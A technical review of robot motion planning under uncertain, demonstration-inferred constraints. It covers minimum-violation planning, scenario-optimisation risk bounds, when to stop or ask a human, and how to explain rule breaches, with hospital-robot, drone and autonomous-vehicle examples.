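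The algorithm searches for the largest block of settings that all pass this test, sets it aside and searches again until none are left. Chou and colleagues prove that for unions of boxes the search finishes in finite time and finds every consistent setting. Each point in space is then safe under all the consistent settings, unsafe under all of them, or unsafe under only some.

To get a posterior, they assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every setting for which it is locally optimal. Applying Bayes' theorem then removes the settings for which it is not locally optimal and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Unlike the maximum-likelihood method of Scobee and Sastry, this does not favour stricter constraints, because two settings that both explain the data keep their prior odds.

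The prior therefore matters a great deal, and a uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. Suppose a speed limit lies between 5 and 10 km/h. If all speeds in that range are equally likely, a robot driving at 7.5 km/h exceeds the limit with probability 0.5. But the designer could equally well express the same range as a pace of 6 to 12 minutes per kilometre. If all paces in that range are equally likely, the robot exceeds the limit with probability 0.67.

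### Finding the smallest-risk plan and replanning

The probability that a plan is safe is the total probability of the constraint settings under which it violates no constraint. That set can have any shape, so calculating its volume exactly is usually impractical. The planner instead chooses a few non-overlapping boxes of settings along with the trajectory, and requires the trajectory to be safe for every setting inside them. With a uniform prior, the boxes' share of the total volume is a lower bound on the plan's probability of being safe. This bound holds if the posterior is right, though a better plan may exist.

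Chou and colleagues have the robot follow the lowest-risk plan when the goal is to reach the destination with few violations. When the goal is a low task cost, the robot minimises that cost divided by the probability of being safe. A plan with a task cost of 10 and a 0.5 probability of being safe scores 20, while one with a cost of 15 and a probability of 0.9 scores 16.7, so the robot chooses the second. The ratio is roughly the expected total cost of repeated attempts until one succeeds, if each attempt has the same cost and succeeds or fails independently.

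For complicated constraints, the planner samples settings from the posterior. It can then use Hauser's minimum constraint removal to find a path that breaks as few of the sampled constraints as possible. The fraction of sampled constraints that a path breaks estimates the probability that it breaks the true constraint. Because the sample is finite, the planner no longer guarantees the stated level of safety.

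As the robot moves, it removes settings that contradict its sensor readings and replans. A single reading can give information about distant places. In one of the paper's examples, a collision on the right-hand side of the space would also remove the uncertainty about the left-hand side, because only obstacles that cover the right side could have caused it.

The robot can prepare many of these new plans in advance. If the model includes every obstacle, the current plan can fail only at points that are unsafe under some consistent setting. One plan had two such points, but the geometry implied that the second could be unsafe only if the first was too, so the robot needed a contingency plan only for the first.

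### The drone and arm experiments

In the main test of the smallest-risk planner, a simulated four-rotor drone carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle. After one demonstration, part of the obstacle's extent was still unknown, and the drone's control limit could be anywhere from 97.85 to 100 on the paper's scale. The drone had to arrive within 30 time steps, and no trajectory could do so while satisfying every possible constraint.

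The first plan climbed over all the possible obstacles at the risk of exceeding the control limit. It satisfied 69.1% of the possible constraints. If it failed, the drone switched to a route around the obstacle. Chou and colleagues drew true constraints at random from the posterior and counted the violations before the drone arrived:

| Planner | Average violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
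| Smallest risk, with replanning | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Sampled constraints | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 | 4.65 |

The second planner added randomly sampled constraints until no trajectory could satisfy them all, then used the last trajectory it had found before that point. The constraints it satisfied were therefore a matter of chance, whereas the smallest-risk planner chose which constraints to satisfy. The optimistic planner avoided only the region that was certainly unsafe, plus a small buffer.

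The safety probabilities of the first plan and its four contingencies imply an average of just over 0.52 violations, close to the observed 0.54. But each violation counts the same, whether the drone grazes the obstacle or hits it squarely. Counting violations also makes sense only if the robot can survive a violation and learn from it, which is a reasonable assumption for a bump against a shelf but not for a collision with a patient.

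The maze test avoided this problem. A drone with a two-metre laser scanner had to cross a maze in which five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but little about their sizes. The drone could enter a doubtful area only if it would be able to see the obstacle in time to brake, so wrong guesses led to extra effort rather than collisions. The average control cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that satisfied every possible constraint and 5.51 for an optimistic planner that explored a likely dead end.

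The third test used a simulated seven-joint arm beside a storage rack, with two demonstrations and 100 sampled constraints. The program planned a route around the shelf, but the arm hit a box that was not in the model. The contact sensor could detect only that some point on the end of the arm had touched something. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program added a second one and replanned. This raised the number of unknown edges from 6 to 12.

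The arm's joints moved 8.19 radians in total. A planner that used neither the demonstrations nor the assumption that obstacles are box-shaped needed 18.24 radians, and an optimistic planner needed 143.31. The optimistic planner treated each blocked movement as unrelated to its neighbours, so after every collision it tried another movement that the same shelf was likely to block.

Replanning was slow when the evidence was ambiguous. Incorporating one contact with 300 candidate points took 30 minutes, whereas a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds in the maze because each point was known to be free or blocked.

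### Scenario optimisation with relaxation

Sampling hypotheses raises the question of how well a plan will do on hypotheses that weren't in the sample. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, give an answer for convex problems. Their program adds a slack $s_i$ to each sampled constraint:

$$\min_{x,\ s \ge 0} \ J(x) + \rho \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x, h_i) \le s_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

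Here $x$ describes the plan, $h_i$ is the $i$-th sampled hypothesis, and $g(x,h_i)$ is positive if the plan breaks a rule in that hypothesis. If a hypothesis contains several rules, $g$ is the largest excess among them. The slacks sum to $N$ times the average violation in the sample, so the program minimises task cost plus a multiple of the estimated expected violation.

The risk of a plan is the probability that it breaks a constraint in a newly drawn hypothesis. The fraction of sampled hypotheses in which the plan breaks a constraint tends to underestimate this risk, because the optimiser moves the plan as close to the sampled constraints as it can. A plan that breaks none of 500 samples may lie on the boundary of the strictest one, and the next sample could be stricter. Campi and Garatti therefore count the binding samples as well as the violated ones. They show that the risk approaches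 this count divided by the number of samples, $N$, as $N$ grows.

Wooding and colleagues state a more recent version of the bound. Let $k$ be the number of violated samples plus the smallest number of binding samples needed to determine the solution. Choose a small probability $\beta$ for the bound to fail, and let $t$ be the solution between 0 and 1 of

$$\frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{i=k}^{N-1} \binom{i}{k}\, t^{\,i-k} = \binom{N}{k}\, t^{\,N-k}$$

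For $k$ below $N$, the risk exceeds $1 - t$ with probability at most $\beta$ over the draw of the samples. The samples must be independent but can come from any distribution, and the solution must be unique. A two-sided version also gives a lower bound, under stronger assumptions.

Suppose the hospital robot is unsure how far it must stay from patients and draws 500 possible distances from a continuous posterior. Each metre of clearance adds 1 to the task cost, and each metre of shortfall from a sampled distance adds a penalty of 0.15. Increasing the clearance is worthwhile while it falls short of at least seven samples, since $7 \times 0.15$ is more than 1 and $6 \times 0.15$ is less. The robot therefore stops at the seventh-largest sample, which is binding, and violates the six larger ones.

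So $k$ is 7. With $\beta$ set to one in a million, the two-sided formula in the toolbox by Wooding and colleagues gives an upper bound of 6.7% on the risk. The bound is higher than the 1.2% of samples the robot breaks because the samples may understate the risk. If the robot satisfied all 500 samples, $k$ would be 1 and the bound would be 4.0%.

Huang, Goulart and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Parametric Optimization Problems*, use a program of the same form to choose how many steps an optimisation solver should run. They suggest a penalty weight of $1/q$ to aim for about $q$ violated samples. The designer can then choose $q$, which is more natural than choosing a penalty per metre.

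The bounds are loose when there are few samples. In a small example with nine samples and $\beta = 0.1$, the toolbox bounded the risk between 9% and 84%. Raising the penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.3 changed the bounds to 2% and 76%.

Rules that either exist or don't create a technical difficulty. If half of 500 samples contain the same marked-area rule, 250 identical constraints may bind at once, a case that Campi and Garatti's theorem excludes. The newer upper bound still holds, and only one of the 250 needs to be counted if one is enough to determine the solution. Huang and colleagues rely on a result of this kind because their step counts are whole numbers and often coincide.

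However, many robot problems are not convex, such as choosing between plans A, B and C or deciding whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The toolbox handles only convex programs, and Wooding and colleagues leave non-convex ones to future versions.

### Guarantees under a wrong posterior

Scenario theory usually starts with real-world data, such as wind speeds on past days, and bounds the risk for another day from the same distribution, which the designer doesn't need to know. When a planner draws its samples from a posterior, the distribution depends on the learner's prior and assumptions about the demonstrators. The bound then covers only the error from using 500 samples instead of the whole posterior, and drawing more samples cannot correct errors in the posterior.

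For example, suppose the porters in the demonstrations passed only patients who needed one metre of clearance, so the posterior is concentrated around one metre. The robot plans to keep 1.2 metres away, with a calculated risk of violation below 6.7%. If patients in the isolation ward need 1.5 metres, the robot breaks the rule every time it passes one of them.

If the hospital has one fixed requirement, the robot either meets it on every trip or breaks it on every trip, so 6.7% does not mean that the robot breaks the rule on up to 6.7% of its trips. The percentage would be a frequency if someone had recorded the requirements in 500 randomly chosen wards and then sent the robot to another ward chosen in the same way.

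The drone experiments have the same limitation. Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the posterior that the planner used, so the close match between predicted and observed violations confirms the calculation but does not test the posterior. The arm's collision tested the posterior because the true layout was not among the hypotheses. That error became apparent only when the arm hit the box, and a wrong hypothesis about a hospital rule may produce no such signal.

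A designer can make some allowance for a missing hypothesis. If there is a probability $\eta$ that the true rule set is not on the list, and the plan's risk is at most $\varepsilon$ when it is, the overall risk is at most

$$\eta + (1 - \eta)\,\varepsilon$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.067$, the overall bound is about 16%. Most of it comes from $\eta$, which the designer has to estimate from experience, such as how often past deployments revealed a rule that nobody had listed.

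If the list includes the right rule sets but their probabilities are doubtful, the planner can take the worst case over several plausible posteriors instead of over individual hypotheses. Suppose one analyst gives the three hospital rules probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The higher of the two expected violations is 6.3 for plan A, 5.7 for plan B and 3.8 for plan C, so the planner chooses C. A one-in-a-million rule cannot determine the choice here unless one analyst gives it a much higher probability.

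## Executing the plan, asking, or stopping

A minimum-violation planner returns the top-ranked plan even if every plan is terrible. If a robot's only options are to hit a patient at 10 km/h or at 12 km/h, the planner returns the plan that hits the patient at 10 km/h and reports success. Sorting violations into levels can hide how bad the chosen plan is. In the planner by Halder and colleagues, the highest level for each rule has no upper limit, so a violation just above the last threshold counts the same as one a hundred times as large.

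*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes a pass/fail test in which a candidate trajectory fails if the optimiser finds a better one. In one scenario, the candidate scored 0.01 for passing too close to a pedestrian, 0.23 for leaving its lane and 0.22 for passing too close to other vehicles. It failed because the optimiser found a trajectory that scored 0.124 for leaving its lane and 0.111 for driving too slowly, and satisfied every other rule. A dangerous trajectory could pass the test if the optimiser found nothing better.

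### Approval and the fail-safe manoeuvre

Halder and colleagues use their minimum-violation planner only after normal planning and any attempt at repair have failed. Because the planner deliberately allows rule violations, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve or reject its trajectory. The vehicle follows the trajectory if it is approved and otherwise performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

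The paper concentrates on the planner. A person would struggle to approve each plan in time, because it covers only three seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to look at the camera images and decide would be approving a plan that ended seven seconds earlier. Human approval is more practical when the vehicle has already stopped, or when the operator approves a type of breach in advance, such as crossing a solid line at low speed to pass a stalled car. An automated check can be fast enough, but it will tend to approve the planner's mistakes if it relies on the same predictions.

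The vehicle also needs a fail-safe manoeuvre ready before it asks for approval. If a collision is already unavoidable, no such manoeuvre exists, and rejecting the least bad plan makes the outcome worse.

### When stopping breaks a rule

The usual fail-safe manoeuvre is to stop, but stopping can itself do harm. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that when a major power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Stopping may be reasonable for one car that cannot handle a situation, but it is much less reasonable for a whole fleet. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles. After each stop, a remote operator also has to check the vehicle and return it to traffic or arrange its removal.

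The law may require a car to stop even when asking a remote operator for help would be enough. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) discusses the German Road Traffic Act, which prescribes a "minimal risk maneuver" when the driving system reaches one of its limits, when a fault impairs it, or when the car reaches the edge of its permitted operating range. A car that needs a remote operator's help has arguably reached a system limit, in which case it would have to perform the maneuver instead of continuing the trip with that help.

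Sometimes stopping is the wrong choice. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, and a robot halfway through lifting a patient doesn't make the patient safe by freezing.

It therefore makes sense to score stopping like any other plan. Suppose the hospital robot assigns independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 to its rules on distance, the marked area and speed. The expected total violations are 3.5 for plan A, 5.7 for plan B and 3.0 for plan C. Stopping breaks none of the three rules, but the robot misses its deadline and blocks the corridor. If it is carrying clean linen, the hospital might score that as 1, and the robot should stop. If it is carrying blood for a transfusion, the score might be 9, and plan C is better.

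### What an answer is worth

The robot could also ask a nurse whether a doubtful rule is real. The value of a question is the amount by which the answer is expected to lower the violation of the best plan:

$$\text{value} = \min_p \mathbb{E}[V(p)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[\min_p \mathbb{E}[V(p) \mid \text{answer}]\right]$$

For the blood delivery, the best plan without asking is C, with an expected violation of 3.0. If the nurse says that the speed limit is real, C is still best, and its expected violation rises to 4. If she says that it isn't, the robot can follow plan A, which then breaks no real rule. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 2.0 and the question is worth 1.0. The other two questions are worth less:

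| Question | Best plan if the rule is real | Best plan if it is not | Average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | C (3.0) | B or C (3.0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Marked area | A (3.5) | C (1.0) | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Speed limit | C (4.0) | A (0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A question has value only if some answer would lead to a better plan. The marked area and the speed limit are equally uncertain, but asking about the speed limit is more valuable. Once the nurse has answered that question, asking about the marked area has no value, because if the speed limit is real, plan C is better than plan A whether or not the marked area is real, and if the speed limit isn't real, plan A has no violations.

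Asking should add at most 1.0 to the total violation, including the effects of the delay and the interruption to the nurse's work. If each minute of waiting adds 0.5, a wait of more than two minutes exceeds this limit.

Waiting can also remove options. Suppose plan C can no longer meet the deadline by the time the nurse replies. If the speed limit is real, the robot is left with plan A and a violation of 7. The average violation over the two answers is then 3.5, so the robot would have done better to follow plan C without asking. For the same reason, it should ask before it takes a step that it can't undo. Once it has driven through wet resin, the answer can only help on later trips. If two plans begin with the same stretch of corridor, the robot can ask on the way and lose no time.

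Answers may also be wrong. If the nurse is right with probability $a$, whichever answer is true, and the robot follows plan C when she says the speed limit is real and plan A when she says it isn't, the expected violation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 2a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 7(1-a) = 4.5 - 2.5a$$

At 90% accuracy this is 2.25, so the question is still worth 0.75. At 60% it rises to 3.0, so the question is worth nothing. Below 60%, a robot that always acts on the answer does worse than one that never asks.

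Asking a human for help can turn a correct stop into a violation, as it did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car stopped and asked a remote agent whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that the bus's red lights were flashing and that the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop. Nobody was hurt.

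A planner can treat a remote agent's answer as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose a car's cameras give a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, and remote agents are right 95% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still $0.045/(0.045 + 0.095)$, or about 32%. Because children may be crossing, the car should stay where it is and ask again, preferably with a different agent.

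### Choosing which questions to ask

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, are stricter than minimum-violation planning because they never let the robot relax a possible constraint without the user's permission. The robot sorts the things it could change, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box, into those it knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it is unsure about. It asks about the last group until it either finds a permitted way to reach its goal or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user. Zhang and colleagues require the robot to reach the goal because otherwise standing still would count as a safe policy.

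The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average. In one example, a robot can reach a switch by two routes. Both would disturb object 1, while one would also disturb object 2 and the other object 3. The probabilities that the user permits disturbing objects 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, respectively. A natural strategy is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the object on it that the user is most likely to let the robot disturb. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with object 1 takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

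Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable when there are many objects. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time, using the smallest sets of objects that would block every route if the user refused them all. In the example, one set contains only object 1, and the other contains objects 2 and 3. A permitted route exists exactly when the user allows at least one object from each set. In their tests, the method found nearly optimal questions with much less computation than an exact search.

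When a rule concerns the order of events, the robot can ask about a whole sequence of actions. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah have the robot perform the sequence whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance that a table setting needs only a bowl and a 30% chance that a plate must come first. Placing the plate and then the bowl would teach it nothing, because that is acceptable either way, so it places the bowl alone and asks whether that was right.

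They tested this in simulation with two demonstrations and one to six questions, running 200 trials for each number of questions. The robot's beliefs ended up closer to the true rules than when it asked about random sequences or received extra demonstrations instead. Extra demonstrations made the robot about as confident as questions did, but often in the wrong rules. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations led it to infer rules that were too strict.

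In a user study, 27 people each gave a robot arm two demonstrations and answered three questions. The robot then set the table correctly in every test, although the formula it rated most likely was exactly right for only 16 of the 27. A robot can therefore behave correctly even when its formula includes a rule that doesn't exist, and that rule might cause a conflict in a later task. The method also assumes that people's answers are always right, and the robot has to risk breaking a real rule to ask a question. That risk is harmless when the robot is placing a bowl, but a hospital robot shouldn't enter an isolation room to find out whether it is allowed in.

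Roy and Huang (2026) avoid that risk in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* by asking about written sequences of events. Their learner keeps every formula, up to a given size, that fits the answers so far. It then searches for a sequence that its current best guess accepts and a rival formula rejects, or the reverse, so every answer eliminates at least one formula. In one example, the true rule is that a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The user rejects the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver". This rules out a weaker formula that only requires a later delivery.

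The user can also give a hint in ordinary language. In this example, a hint reduced the number of labelled sequences from 20 to 16. The learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all the rival formulas. After ten initial sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 more if any sequence was allowed, and 2.5 more if the sequences had to be possible in a given environment. Hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. But the teacher was simulated, and a tired nurse would make mistakes. A single wrong answer would eliminate the true rule, because the learner discards every formula that contradicts an answer.

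Some constraints are easier to show than to describe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a learner that chooses a start and a goal for which a demonstration would be informative. It then asks a person to show how to get from one to the other, which never requires the person to demonstrate a violation.

The hospital could have most of these exchanges before the robot starts work, when a slow answer does no harm. Although the hospital can't foresee every conflict, it can settle the doubtful rules that are likely to matter often.

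### Explaining a breach

After a robot breaks a rule, people will want to know why. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that justifying behaviour in response to blame requires explicit references to norms, so a robot needs to store its norms in a form it can put into words. Their planner chooses at each step which norms to suspend, and a record of those choices shows which norm the robot set aside and for how long. The integer used by Halder and colleagues is also easy to decode because each group of binary digits gives the violation level of one rule, whereas a weighted total of 6 could come from many combinations of violations.

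The hospital robot should explain why it broke a rule as well as name the rule. If it follows plan C, it breaks both the speed limit and the marked-area rule, for different reasons. All three plans exceed the speed limit, so the robot found no way to obey it and arrive on time. Plan A would have avoided the marked area, but the robot chose to enter it because waiting for the people to pass would have meant driving much too fast. An explanation that mentions only a conflict between rules would leave out this choice, which is the part a nurse might dispute.

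The explanation should also mention any doubt that affected the plan. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for the three rules, the robot follows plan A because it estimates that the speed limit probably doesn't exist. It would have chosen plan C if it had been certain of all three rules. If the robot reports this, staff can tell it that the limit is real.

Unless the robot has proved that no compliant plan exists, it should report only that it did not find one. In the simple test problems used by Halder and colleagues, their baseline solver found the true optimum only 63% of the time.

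### Ceilings on violation

A designer could set an absolute ceiling on each violation and reject any plan that exceeds it, however well the plan ranks. The main argument for a ceiling is that it limits the damage from mistakes elsewhere. Suppose someone enters a weight of 0.1 for speeding instead of 1. With all three rules certain, the weighted totals become 0.7 for plan A, 6.3 for plan B and 4.2 for plan C, so the planner chooses plan A, which has a speeding violation of 7. A ceiling of 5 on speeding would block that plan. Staff can also check a ceiling against a log without knowing the weights or probabilities.

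The main argument against ceilings is that, as hard constraints, they can rule out every plan. Suppose the hospital sets ceilings of 2 for distance, 3 for the marked area and 5 for speed. Plan A exceeds the speed ceiling, plan B the distance ceiling and plan C the marked-area ceiling, so the robot has to stop. If the floor marking is left over from building work, plan C's only real violation is 2 for speeding, and the robot has failed to deliver the blood because of a rule that no longer applies.

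Multiplying each violation by the probability of its rule before applying the ceiling would help here. With a probability of 0.5, plan C's marked-area violation counts as 2 and passes. But if a rule has a probability of 0.01, a violation of 100 would count as 1 and also pass, even though ceilings are usually meant to prevent such disasters. It seems safer to keep strict ceilings for rules that people have written down or confirmed. When a plan exceeds the ceiling for an inferred rule, the planner could ask instead of automatically rejecting the plan. It should first consider that the conflict itself may be evidence against the rule.

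Ceilings also have to apply to the whole trip, not just to each plan. A car that replans every 0.2 seconds could keep the time spent in the wrong lane below the ceiling in every three-second plan and still drive in that lane for an hour.

A ceiling also doesn't help when stopping exceeds it too. Suppose the hospital won't accept any violation above 5, and failing to deliver the blood scores 9. Rejecting plans A, B and C then means not delivering the blood, which the ceiling also forbids. If nobody can answer in time, the planner still has to choose the least bad option, which may be stopping.
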